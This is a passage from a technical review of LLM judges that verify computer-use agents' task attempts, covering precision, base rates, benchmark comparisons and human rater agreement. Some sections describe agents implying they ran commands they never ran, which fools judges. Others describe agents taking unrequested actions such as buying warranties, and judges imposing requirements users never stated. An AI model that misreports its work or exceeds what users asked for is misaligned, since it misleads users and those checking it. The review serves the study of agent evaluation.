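Li and colleagues also audited their judge, Gemini 3 Pro, on benchmark tasks before using it on model-generated tasks. Their reference labels came from the benchmark's functional checks, so neither annotator fatigue nor the judge's verdict could affect them. The judge's verdicts matched these labels 83.0% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were wrong acceptances and how many were wrong rejections. If the judge accepted half of the attempts, its precision could be anywhere from 66%, if every error was a wrong acceptance, to 100%, if every error was a wrong rejection.

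Jang and colleagues report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, wrongly accepted six attempts and wrongly rejected eight, so its count of successes was too low by two in 128 attempts. But the errors differed by task type. On tasks within a single app, it wrongly accepted three of 26 attempts and wrongly rejected none, which raised the success rate by 12 points. On tasks that span several apps, it wrongly rejected five of 58 attempts and wrongly accepted none, which lowered the rate by 9 points. The counts are small, but taken at face value, these errors make the gap between the easier single-app tasks and the harder multi-app tasks look 20 points wider than it is.

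The same audit shows why the best judge for scoring a benchmark may not be the best filter for training data. Jang and colleagues had five other models judge the same 128 attempts. The full-size GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa, 0.51, because it rejected 27 successful attempts, more than half of all the successes. But only one of the 26 attempts it accepted was a failure, compared with six of 50 for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 therefore had a precision of 96%, against 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini, which had a much better kappa. The difference in precision could be chance, but a developer with plenty of attempts might prefer the stricter judge.

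GPT-5.4 Mini's agreement with people also varied by agent. It was 89% on Claude Opus 4.6's attempts, 81% on GPT-5.4 Mini's own and 75% on Gemini 3 Flash's. The last two figures are based on 32 attempts each, with one annotator per attempt and less calibration between annotators, so some of the drop may come from the human labels.

### Auditing accepted and rejected attempts separately

Shi and colleagues avoided several of these problems with a stratified sample. For each of the 16 applications, they drew 30 attempts that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected. Three annotators, who could not see the judge's scores, labelled each attempt as a full success, a partial success or a failure.

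Of the 480 accepted attempts, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the 480 rejected attempts, 25 were full successes, 406 were partial successes and 49 were failures. Only about a tenth of the rejected attempts were outright failures, so easy cases can't explain much of the high agreement.

A half-and-half sample distorts the overall error rate unless the judge really accepts half of all attempts. Shi and colleagues therefore weighted each group by its true share. Let $a$ be the share of all attempts that the judge accepts, $v$ the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and $u$ the share of rejected attempts that succeeded. Then

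$$\text{agreement} = a\,v + (1-a)(1-u)$$

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{(1-a)\,u}{a\,v + (1-a)\,u}$$

The judge accepted about 53% of attempts on average. The share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, $v$, is 475/480, and the share of rejected attempts that had succeeded, $u$, is 25/480. These figures give 97% agreement, a false negative rate of about 4.5% and a false positive rate of about 1.2%. The 5.2% that Shi and colleagues report as a "false negative rate" is $u$.

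The two figures are close here only because the judge accepts about half of all attempts. With the same audit counts and an acceptance rate of 10%, $u$ would still be 5.2%, but the judge would reject 32% of all successes. Reweighting matters most for hard tasks, where a judge accepts few attempts and a small error rate in the large rejected group can mean many lost successes.

The larger sample also narrows the uncertainty. Five imperfect attempts in 480 is 1.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.4%. The 1.0% is Shi and colleagues' best estimate of the error rate in the training labels, although they call it an upper bound, and the true rate could be more than twice as high. If the error rates stayed the same but the agent succeeded only 5% of the time, precision would be about 80%.

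### Why the CUA-Universe judge may do so well

CUA-Universe uses GPT-5.4 as its judge and gives it much better evidence than Claude 3 Sonnet had in 2024. The judge receives up to 15 screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, including the output of each command and a code showing whether the command ran without error. Many of the commands read details from a file, such as the layers in an image or the value of a spreadsheet cell. For tasks that produce a file, the judge is instructed to treat the command output as authoritative and not to penalise the agent for a screen that hasn't refreshed.

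A judge that sees command output is doing something close to a functional check, because the computer produces that output, whereas the agent could invent a final answer. The agent still chooses which commands to run, so the record may leave out details that would reveal a mistake.

This is a likely explanation for the high figure, but Shi and colleagues did not test the judge without the command output. Screening the tasks could also have helped. Before a task entered the pipeline, another model briefly tried it in the live application and discarded or rewrote it if it was impossible or ambiguous. The agent also succeeded on about 55% of attempts, which makes high precision much easier to reach.

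The labels may also have been generous. The judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1, and the pipeline accepts scores of 0.75 or higher. According to the prompt, scores from 0.7 to 0.9 mean that the task is mostly complete with minor issues. Yet the annotators called 99% of accepted attempts full successes, so either the judge rarely gave accepted attempts scores in that range or the annotators overlooked minor flaws. Shi and colleagues don't say how often the three annotators agreed, or whether they opened the finished files. If the annotators relied on the same command output as the judge, they could have missed the same mistakes.

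### Two judges that agree can both be wrong

Some teams compare their judge with another model instead of with people. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a dataset for training agents to delegate work while giving each helper access only to the files and tools it needs. GLM-5.2 judged the attempts, and GPT-6 Sol rejudged a random sample of 100 using the same inputs and criteria. The two models agreed on 91%. These judges read text and files, not screenshots, but comparing one model with another has the same problem for any kind of judge.

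When two judges disagree about whether an attempt succeeded, exactly one of them is wrong. Nine disagreements in 100 attempts therefore mean at least nine mistakes between them, so their average accuracy is at most 95.5%. It could be much lower, because both judges can make the same mistake. If both wrongly accepted the same 20 failures, they could still agree on 91 attempts, but neither would be more than 80% accurate. GLM-5.2 accepted 65% of the full dataset. If it accepted 65 of these 100 attempts, including those 20 failures, its precision would be at most 69%.

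Two judges that each accepted 65% of attempts at random would agree only about 55% of the time, so the 91% agreement shows that these two respond to some of the same features. Those features could include success, but also a neatly formatted result. *From Procedures to Permissions* reasonably treats the 91% as evidence that the filter doesn't depend much on which of the two models does the judging. It also treats the figure as support for using such a filter at all, which doesn't follow. GLM-5.2 is also the method's default model for writing the tasks and attempting them, so the filter may miss errors that the same model made in the data.

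The sample was well chosen because it was drawn before filtering and so included rejected attempts. Human labels for the same 100 trajectories would have given a first estimate of both error rates.

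## Independent benchmarks of judges against human raters

Most of those audits tested one judge on attempts from one source, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark gives many judges the same attempts and compares each verdict with a human label.

Lù and colleagues published AgentRewardBench, which has 1,302 attempts at web tasks, in April 2025. *CUARewardBench*, published by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team in October 2025, has 272 attempts at desktop tasks. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) introduced CUAVerifierBench in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It has 246 web attempts in two parts, which different people labelled. *OSReward*, from July 2026, has 1,019 attempts on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, has 931 attempts on Android phones.

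| Benchmark | Attempts | Share that succeeded | Judges tested | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues (web) | 1,302 | 27% | 12 | Six web-agent researchers |
| *CUARewardBench* (desktop) | 272 | 51% | Seven open models, with two prompts | Expert annotators |
| Rosset and colleagues (web) | 140 + 106 | About 57% and 16% | Two older designs and their own | In-house experts; two outside raters per attempt |
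| *OSReward* (four platforms) | 1,019 | 43% | 27 models, one prompt | Three raters per attempt, with senior reviewers for splits |
| Wang and colleagues (phone) | 931 | 53% | Six methods on five models | Two to four raters per attempt |

The 27% comes from a count by Rosset and colleagues. The two shares for their own benchmark are estimates based on the error rates they report.

### Low precision when few attempts succeed

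For AgentRewardBench, agents built on four models attempted 351 tasks, ranging from online shopping to office software. Twelve judges assessed the results from different inputs. Five received the final screenshot. One of these was AER-V, an earlier design, and the other four were a simpler judge that Lù and colleagues wrote and ran on four models. Another five used the same simple judge but received the page's accessibility tree, which is text, instead of the screenshot. The last two were the judge from the NNetNav pipeline, which reads summaries of how the page's text changed, and AER-C, which reads another model's caption of the final page.

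Giving judges the screenshot made little difference to precision. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest, 69.8%, and the best screenshot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 69.4%. NNetNav's judge had the lowest, 52.5%, though this may differ in NNetNav's own pipeline, where a model writes each instruction after the attempt.

These figures are much lower than the 82.9% precision that *CUARewardBench* reports for its best judge, the open model GLM-4.5V, mostly because a smaller share of the attempts in AgentRewardBench succeeded. GPT-4o accepted 83.1% of AgentRewardBench's successful attempts. Its precision and the benchmark's 27% success rate imply that it also accepted about 14% of the failed ones. GLM-4.5V accepted 77.0% of successful attempts and 16.5% of failed ones, so its error rate was higher on both. If half of the attempts in each benchmark had succeeded, GPT-4o's precision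 would be about 86% and GLM-4.5V's about 82%.

That comparison is probably unfair to GLM-4.5V, because AgentRewardBench has more easy failures. The agent ran out of steps in 707 AgentRewardBench attempts, and 94% of those were failures. A judge could presumably reject many of them without looking closely. In the worst case, where GPT-4o made all its wrong acceptances on attempts where the agent stopped by itself, it accepted 45% of the failures in that group. The true figure may be lower, but it is likely to be well above 14%. CUARewardBench has fewer easy cases because its builders dropped every task that none or nearly all of their agents solved.

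### Two widely used judges on a weak agent

All the attempts in CUAVerifierBench come from Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft experts labelled 140 of them, and raters from the company Browserbase labelled the other 106, which are on a different set of tasks. Rosset and colleagues used both parts to test two judges that existing benchmarks rely on. WebVoyager's judge, running on GPT-4o, sees up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge, running on o4-mini, lists the task's key requirements, then picks out relevant screenshots and reads all the actions, but it doesn't see the final answer.

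| Judge | Part | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | In-house | 0.45 | 0.24 | About 70% |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 0.60 | 0.12 | About 22% |
| WebJudge | In-house | 0.22 | 0.33 | About 80% |
| WebJudge | Browserbase | 0.40 | 0.12 | About 29% |

If a developer had filtered the Browserbase attempts with WebVoyager's judge, almost four out of five of the attempts kept would have been failures. The low base rate of success explains most of the drop in precision from one part to the other, but the false positive rates also rose, even with the same agent and judges. A judge's false positive rate on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, even for the same agent.

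The Browserbase raters had revised their labels after reading another model's reasoning, changing roughly a dozen from success to failure. Even if the older judges had accepted all of those attempts, their false positive rates against the original labels would be about 0.54 and 0.31, so the revisions can explain only part of the increase.

Using a newer model, GPT-5.2, made both judges stricter. WebVoyager's false positive rate fell to 0.10 on the in-house part and 0.28 on the Browserbase part, and WebJudge's fell to 0.07 and 0.26. But WebJudge then rejected 57% of the real successes in the in-house part.

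### Near 90% overall, far lower on hard cases

*OSReward* is the broadest of these tests. It ran agents from four model families for up to 100 steps on its own setup of machines, phones and browsers, and people wrote or checked every instruction. All 27 judges received the same prompt, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both at 89.5%. With 1,019 attempts, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so the three are effectively tied. Opus 4.8 is from May 2026 and GPT-5.5 is from April 2026, and newer models may well do better.

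Wang and colleagues found almost the same top accuracy on phone tasks. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots spread across the attempt, was right 90.9% of the time. For some models, accuracy depended heavily on the judging method. GPT-5 mini's ranged from 76.4% to 90.8% on the same attempts.

*OSReward* also tests judges on 284 difficult attempts, mostly ones on which its human annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers checked the labels again. Opus 4.8 again came first, but its accuracy was only 69.7%. About 70% of these attempts are failures, so a program that always answered "fail" would score about the same.

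Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects, so always answering "fail" scores 50% on any mix of attempts. Opus 4.8 scores 69.7% on the hard set, considerably better than that. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the hard set, GPT-5.2 has higher plain accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63.0% against 59.2%) but lower balanced accuracy (53.8% against 68.1%). GPT-5.2 leads on plain accuracy mainly because it rejected most attempts, and most attempts in the set were failures.

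The full set includes the hard cases, so comparing the two scores shows where the mistakes are. Opus 4.8 misjudged about 105 attempts, 86 of them hard cases, and was right on 97% of the 735 attempts outside the hard set. A good judge's accuracy in a training pipeline therefore depends heavily on how many attempts resemble the hard set. The builders chose that set for difficulty, so it can't be used to estimate how common such attempts are.

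### Lenient and strict judges

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. The table shows four of *OSReward*'s judges. The last column gives the calculated share of each judge's accepted runs that would be real successes if the agent succeeded 20% of the time.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard failures caught | Precision at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
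| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 77.3% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% | 32% |

Qwen3-VL-30B caught 46% of all failures but only about 3 of the 198 hard ones, so on the hard set it is little better than a program that always answers "success". The larger Qwen3-VL-235B caught only 2.5% of the hard failures. ANCHOR, one of the desktop pipelines above, uses a related model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as its judge, but *OSReward* did not test that version. If it is similarly lenient, ANCHOR's 87% precision is probably due more to a high success rate among the attempts, helped by descriptions written to fit them, than to the judge's ability to spot failures.

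GPT-5.2 ranks fifteenth in overall accuracy, but by this calculation it would produce the cleanest training data of all 27 judges. However, it rejects 27% of all successes and 70% of the hard ones.

Judges are much more often too lenient than too strict. Across all the judges in *OSReward*, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections by three to one, and for the strongest judges by about two to one. Only a few models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, lean towards rejection.

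However, developers can't safely infer how strict a judge will be from the model alone, because this can change from one test to another. GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of all successful attempts in the iPhone audit by Jang and colleagues, but accepted 87.3% of the successes in *OSReward*. GPT-5 mini tends to be lenient in *OSReward*. But when Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong with GPT-5 mini, 30 of the 48 mistakes were wrong rejections. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were wrong acceptances, which fits the leniency of Qwen models elsewhere. The judging prompt can also change how strict a model is. With a less demanding prompt, GLM-4.5V accepted more successes in *CUARewardBench* but caught fewer failures.

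### When a program supplies the reference label

Some tests of judges use functional checks instead of human labels. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five older models the instruction and final screenshot from tasks in three desktop benchmarks, and treated each benchmark's own success check as correct. Accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 on macOS, 0.66 to 0.75 on Windows and 0.68 to 0.79 on Linux. GPT-4o was best on macOS and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the other two.

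When the judge and the rule-based check disagree in this test, either could be wrong. On AgentRewardBench, the official rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the web attempts that experts considered successful. In a pilot study for *OSReward*, even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checks on about a quarter of desktop attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.79 on Linux is at least as high as those judges' roughly 75% agreement, although it is a much older model and saw only one screenshot. The two tests used different attempts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems unlikely to be the better judge, so agreement with desktop checks may be a poor way to tell good judges from mediocre ones.

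The same five models did much worse in an earlier test with human labels. In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) had three agents attempt 1,260 tasks in 42 macOS applications. The models' accuracy as judges ranged from 0.52 to 0.73, compared with 0.82 or higher on the macOS tasks in the later study. The tasks and agents also differed, so the labels may not be the main cause of the gap.

### How often people agree with each other

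As in the builders' own audits, some of the judges' apparent mistakes are errors or differences of opinion in the human labels. The table shows how often two raters agreed in four of the benchmarks. The kappas marked "about" or "at most" were calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Benchmark | Attempts compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | One agent's attempts on WebArena | 89.3% | About 0.78 |
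| Wang and colleagues | All 931 phone attempts | 88.4% | About 0.77 |
| *OSReward* | 1,128 attempts, before reviewers discarded 109 | 83.3% | At most 0.67 |
| Rosset and colleagues, first labels | 103 web attempts | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues, revised labels | The same 103 | 82.5% | 0.53 |

The 89.3% agreement between annotators covers only a small part of AgentRewardBench. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label the GPT-4o agent's attempts on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks they drew on. Agreement could be higher or lower on the other four, which include long office tasks and tasks that depend on images.

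In *OSReward*, all three raters agreed on 75% of attempts. The paper also reports a "calibrated" value of 0.797 for Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters. Pairs of raters agreed 83.3% of the time, and for a yes-or-no question the usual formula gives at most about 0.67 at that rate, so the calibration must have raised the value considerably. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the 282 attempts on which the raters split and decided the verdict together. When reviewers later re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set, they found 18 wrong labels, about 5%.

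### When raters read a model's reasoning

The Browserbase raters first labelled each attempt on their own. They then saw the verdict and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, a judge that Rosset and colleagues built, and could change their labels. They changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, or 16.6%. In 31 of these cases they switched from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier, and they moved away from its verdict in only one. The share of attempts labelled successful fell from just over a quarter to about a sixth.

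The raters agreed more often after this, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because having fewer successes raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%.

At least some of the changes were corrections. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so a rater was inclined to trust the result, but the model identified a cheaper car in the same list. People can easily miss a detail like this in a long attempt. But the experiment included no deliberately wrong reasoning, so it didn't measure how often raters would have been persuaded by a mistake.

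*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which collects human labels for individual steps of desktop attempts, avoids this problem by measuring reliability against labels that a reviewer gave before seeing the annotators' own.

Experts can also disagree with the human labels a benchmark uses as ground truth. Rosset and colleagues had one expert review 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes and in which the agent stopped within its step limit. The expert considered eight to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

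Eight in 30 is 27%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but in the terms used here it is one minus the precision of the human labels, because the expert reviewed only attempts marked as successes. A similar review of attempts marked as failures might have found some that had succeeded. The expert also applied Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight.

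### What "as well as humans" can mean

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. On the Browserbase attempts, this holds only for the labels that raters had revised after reading the verifier's reasoning. The verifier's kappa with those labels was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between the raters. Its kappa with the raters' original labels was 0.39, well below the raters' 0.57.

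Such comparisons can also make a judge look more accurate relative to humans than it is. The judge's score measures agreement with a label that combines several people's views, while the human score measures agreement between two individuals. Combined labels are usually wrong less often than individual ones. Suppose two raters are each wrong on 11.5% of attempts, independently of each other. They will agree 79.6% of the time, as the Browserbase raters did at first. A judge that matches perfectly correct labels 79.6% of the time would appear to be as good as a human, but it would be wrong on 20.4% of attempts, nearly twice as often as either rater.

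*OSReward* allows a fairer comparison, in which Opus 4.8 seems roughly as accurate as one trained annotator working alone, or slightly worse. The model matched the final labels 89.7% of the time. The 83.3% agreement rate between pairs of raters is not a comparable figure, because it doesn't measure how often a single rater matched the final label. All three raters matched it on the 75% of attempts where they agreed. On the rest, two matched it if the reviewers sided with the majority, and one if they sided with the minority. A single rater's average accuracy was therefore between 83% and 92%, ignoring the discarded attempts and later corrections. It was probably in the upper part of that range, because the majority is usually more likely to be right.

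The same reasoning makes its 69.7% on the hard set look less alarming. When three raters split two to one, at most two of them are right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 67%. The hard set consists mostly of such attempts, so a single annotator would probably have struggled with it too.

A judge can make as many mistakes as a person and still be worse for training. When several people label an attempt independently, some of their mistakes cancel out. A judge that leans towards acceptance makes the same kind of mistake throughout the dataset. Opus 4.8, for example, wrongly accepted about 64 attempts and wrongly rejected about 39.

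Some disagreements are about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a table through the booking site Resy and gets one through OpenTable. Reasonable people could differ on whether that is good enough, and a better judge can't settle it unless someone chooses a rule. *OSReward* counts answers that an agent guesses without checking as failures, even when they are correct, and its judging prompt includes this rule. A judge without that instruction could look lenient on this benchmark just because it applied a different standard.

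The choice of standard can change the results as much as the choice of judge. Suppose 27% of the trajectories AgentRewardBench labels successful were really failures, and GPT-4o accepted those at the same rate as the others. GPT-4o's same verdicts would then have a precision of about 51% instead of 70%.

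## What judges get wrong, case by case

Most judges in these benchmarks are lenient. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias, a tendency to approve flawed trajectories even when the prompt spells out what counts as success. They measured it on about 1,300 attempts at tasks from VisualWebArena (910 web tasks, many involving pictures) and OSWorld (369 desktop tasks). An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at 47% of the web tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model that specialises in operating screens, succeeded at 22% of the desktop tasks.

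Andrade and colleagues tested 14 judge settings, which varied the model and whether it used extended reasoning. Each judge received all the screenshots and actions but not the agent's reasoning, and labeled the attempt a success, partial success or failure. Only "success" counted as acceptance, so an uncertain judge could reject an attempt by labeling it a partial success.

The table shows five of the 14 settings. The first two columns of figures are averages over the two benchmarks.

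| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures caught, web | Failures caught, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 26% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 42% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 52% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 71% | 86% |

In 12 of the 14 settings, the judge accepted more than 85% of the successes but caught between 34% and 78% of the failures. The paper's text describes failure detection "as low as 50%", but four settings in its results are below that.

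On the web tasks, keeping only the attempts that Gemini 2.5 Lite accepted would have raised the share of real successes from 47% to only 52%. Filtering with GPT-5 instead would have raised it to 72%.

Functional checks supplied the reference labels. Andrade and colleagues first repaired the web benchmark's checks, which raised their agreement with human labels from 85% to 98% on the VisualWebArena attempts in AgentRewardBench. They did not repair the desktop checks, so some of the desktop failures that judges seemed to miss may have been successes. Even so, every judge tested on both benchmarks caught a larger share of the desktop failures, probably because the weaker desktop agent's failures were more obvious.

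### The cheapest deodorant

One web task was to buy the cheapest deodorant in a certain category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped without comparing prices or checking out. The judge called this a success and wrote that the agent had "successfully added the cheapest deodorant" and completed every necessary step.

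Nothing in the trajectory showed that this deodorant was the cheapest. The judge seems to have repeated the instruction's description as a fact about the product in the cart. Its written reasoning looks like a check of the requirements but contains no comparison with what happened on screen.

Andrade and colleagues gave the same attempt to a second judge, whose prompt had detailed advice for different kinds of web task. It included a warning that if an agent is asked for the top items in a shop and doesn't sort them first, the task has probably failed. The judge accepted the attempt anyway, quoting the product's long name as a match for the request. That name doesn't include the word "killer", though the packaging might.

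In a similar task, the user wanted the cheapest red blanket. This time the second judge identified the problem, writing that the agent's claim to have found the cheapest one was misleading because the agent hadn't compared prices. It still accepted the attempt because there was a red blanket in the cart. Better visual perception wouldn't have prevented this error, since the judge had already found the flaw but treated it as unimportant.

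Some verdicts like these count as correct. Another agent had to buy the cheapest canvas print with grapes on it and bought the first search result without sorting by price. The functional check accepted the purchase, and so did the judge, which praised the agent for correctly identifying the cheapest option. This counts as agreement in the error statistics, but an agent that trains on the trajectory still learns to buy the first result.

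### Unfinished tasks make up most of the errors

*OSReward* used a strong vision-language model to sort its judges' wrong verdicts into six kinds, and people then checked the labels. In three of these, the judge accepted a run that had failed: the agent stopped short of the goal, acted on the wrong target in a way that looked plausible, or hit an error that didn't show in the final screens or the agent's closing message.

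Accepting an incomplete task accounts for two-thirds of all errors. There are three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, so the other two kinds of wrong acceptance can't make up much more than 8% of errors. But the split depends on how the labelling model handled errors that fit more than one category. For example, an agent that edits the wrong file has also left the task incomplete.

According to *OSReward*, this kind of wrong acceptance was every judge's most common mistake and made up at least 48% of each judge's errors. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, which by the paper's own figures wrongly rejected about 119 attempts and wrongly accepted about 45, so wrong acceptances of all kinds were 28% of its errors. The claim probably covers only the seven judges whose errors the paper charts.

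On the hard set, judges did worst on Windows and best on phones. Phone tasks take around a dozen steps, while Windows tasks can run to 100 steps on very high-resolution screens, so judges have more to miss and smaller text to read. The full benchmark has only 105 Windows attempts, and the hard set includes only some of them, so the ranking is not very reliable.

Of the types of failure, judges had the most trouble with perception errors, where the agent misread the screen or overlooked something on it. Action errors, where the agent had the right plan and target but clicked or typed the wrong thing, were the next hardest. Planning and reasoning errors were easier to catch, and they are also the most common type, present in 86% of the failed attempts in the full set. A bad plan is often obvious from the agent's text, but catching a misread number requires comparing it with the screenshot.

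Studies seem to disagree on whether judges do worse on long trajectories. Andrade and colleagues found that three judges caught, on average, 41% of failures in OSWorld attempts of up to 10 steps but 89% in attempts of more than 30. *OSReward* also tested judges on OSWorld, but found that past 16 steps their accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%.

The two tests used different attempts and showed the judges different things. Only 2% of UI-TARS's attempts beyond 30 steps succeeded, and many of the failures were easy to spot because the agent kept opening irrelevant programs or deleted files. *OSReward* used OSWorld attempts that mostly succeeded, so its long attempts probably included more that nearly worked. Its judges also saw only the last five screenshots, while Andrade and colleagues' judges saw all of them. An attempt's length alone is therefore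 a poor indication of how hard it is to judge.

### How failures get through

The simplest way to fool a judge is to claim success. In one of *OSReward*'s examples, the task required the agent to run `git status`, a command that lists changed files in a programming project. The agent's text implied that it had, but neither the command nor its output appeared in the terminal. Judges rely heavily on such text, and removing it changes far more of their verdicts than changing the screenshots does. This reliance can't fully explain their leniency, however, because Andrade and colleagues' judges were lenient without seeing the agent's reasoning.

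Sometimes the judge does not see the evidence of failure. An agent working in LibreCAD, a technical drawing program, tried several times to insert an image and got errors, then saved the file successfully. The drawing was wrong, but the save made it look finished. A judge that receives only the last few screenshots may never see the error messages, and a saved file looks much the same whatever it contains.

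In other cases the evidence is visible on the screen. One agent had to look up Nvidia's beta on Yahoo Finance. Beta measures how strongly a share price moves with the market. The agent reached the right page but misread both the figure and the period it covered. In another attempt, the agent saved a spreadsheet with a plausible formula that returned zero, although the numbers it was meant to process were visibly not zero. To catch either mistake, a judge has to read the values on the screen and check whether they make sense, not just recognise the right page or a plausible formula.

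The judge can also make the same perceptual mistake as the agent. Andrade and colleagues describe a task that depended on counting objects in a picture, and both the agent and the judge miscounted. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but many vision-language models are known to count poorly, so a different judge might have failed too.

An answer can be correct even when nothing in the trajectory supports it. In one task, a user asked for the location given in a listing whose picture had a Black Friday logo. The agent's first action was to name a neighbourhood in Washington, D.C., without opening the listing. The judge accepted the answer and explained that it was the location shown on the product page, but that page never appears in the trajectory. The answer matched the expected one, so the benchmark's functional check also recorded a success.

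That attempt would count as a failure under *OSReward*'s rule against unchecked answers. In one of the paper's examples, the agent recommended a documentary as recently popular, although the page dated it to 2017 and nothing supported the claim. This stricter rule seems better for training data, since an agent that imitates lucky guesses will usually guess wrong.

### Actions that nobody requested

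An agent can also do everything the user wanted but take extra actions the user didn't ask for. Rosset and colleagues mention adding extra items to a shopping cart, enrolling the user in services, and buying a warranty along with the product. Most users would consider buying the warranty a failure. Success criteria written before the attempt are unlikely to rule it out, because nobody can list every unwanted thing an agent might do.

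*OSReward* measured how well judges notice milder cases. Its annotators rated successful attempts on whether the agent had stuck to the task. Of 439 attempts, 380 received the top rating and 59 received a lower one for small lapses with negligible or temporary effects. Examples in the rating guidelines include accidentally clicking on an advertisement and briefly archiving an email. GPT-5.5 was the best judge, averaging 58.7% across the two ratings. A judge that gave every attempt the same rating would score 50%. Most judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done.

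The ratings are weak evidence about serious side effects, because they exclude the one attempt that caused lasting harm. Judges may be better at noticing that an agent deleted someone's mail than that it briefly archived a message. But a pipeline that records only success or failure will keep the small lapses in its training data, and an agent trained on them may repeat them where they do more harm.

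### How good attempts get rejected

Wrong rejections are less common and get less attention, but they can still distort the training data if a judge keeps rejecting the same kind of successful attempt.

One cause of wrong verdicts is that judges add requirements the user never stated. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria and found that models often add them when writing rubrics. Each one the agent fails to satisfy lowers its score, even if it did exactly what the user asked. Andrade and colleagues give an example from a judge that didn't use a rubric. The user's request allowed an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent had met it, but the judge insisted on the cheapest option across both states. Because the judge was supervising the agent live, the agent resumed work after the rejection, couldn't find its way back to Ohio, and ran out of steps, so a task it had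 completed ended in failure.

Rubrics can also penalize one mistake several times, a problem Rosset and colleagues call cascading errors. In an invented example, a user wants a table at around seven o'clock, and a rubric gives one point each for choosing the restaurant, setting the party size, selecting the 7:00 slot, confirming 7:00 on the booking page and reporting 7:00 to the user. An agent that takes the 7:15 slot loses three points out of five and scores 0.4. With a single item for the time, it would lose one point out of three and score 0.67. A pipeline that accepts scores above 0.5 would reject the booking under the first rubric and accept it under the second. Cascading errors matter most when a pipeline turns the score into a yes-or-no decision, and when the first problem was minor or outside the agent's control.

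A judge may also reject a success because the final screen doesn't confirm it. *OSReward* calls this ambiguous completion. An agent might change a setting early on, close the window and move on to the next part of the task, so the last five screenshots show no sign of the change. The judges split on one success in the hard set, a long spreadsheet task that required them to track many steps and then verify the finished sheet. The agent's record of its actions could supply the missing evidence, but a judge that relies more on the record will also accept more false claims.

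In the remaining wrong rejections in *OSReward*, the agent took an unexpected route or a harmless detour. Andrade and colleagues report an extreme example, in which a user wanted to know the engine hours of a red boat in an online listing. The agent read the answer, 80, from the page it was already on. The judge rejected the attempt because the agent hadn't searched for the boat. The agent then searched and gave the same answer, and the judge rejected it again because the agent hadn't opened the listing. The judge accepted the answer on the third attempt, after the agent had opened the listing.

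Andrade and colleagues partly defend this strictness, because searching and checking are good habits on harder tasks. That's a fair point when the agent gets another chance, but a filter doesn't give it one. The judge would have thrown away the shortest correct trajectory, and if it did so consistently, the agent would learn to take unnecessary steps.

Judges also occasionally misapply a rule. *OSReward* instructed them to fail any attempt permanently blocked by an outside obstacle, such as a captcha. Misapplying this rule caused 0.6% of the errors. A judge can see a captcha in the record and miss that the agent later got past it.

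### Instructions that have no right verdict

Each of these counts as an error only if the task has a right answer. Synthetic tasks often don't have one, because a model may write an instruction without information about what the website or program can do, or may leave out a detail needed to determine whether an attempt succeeded.

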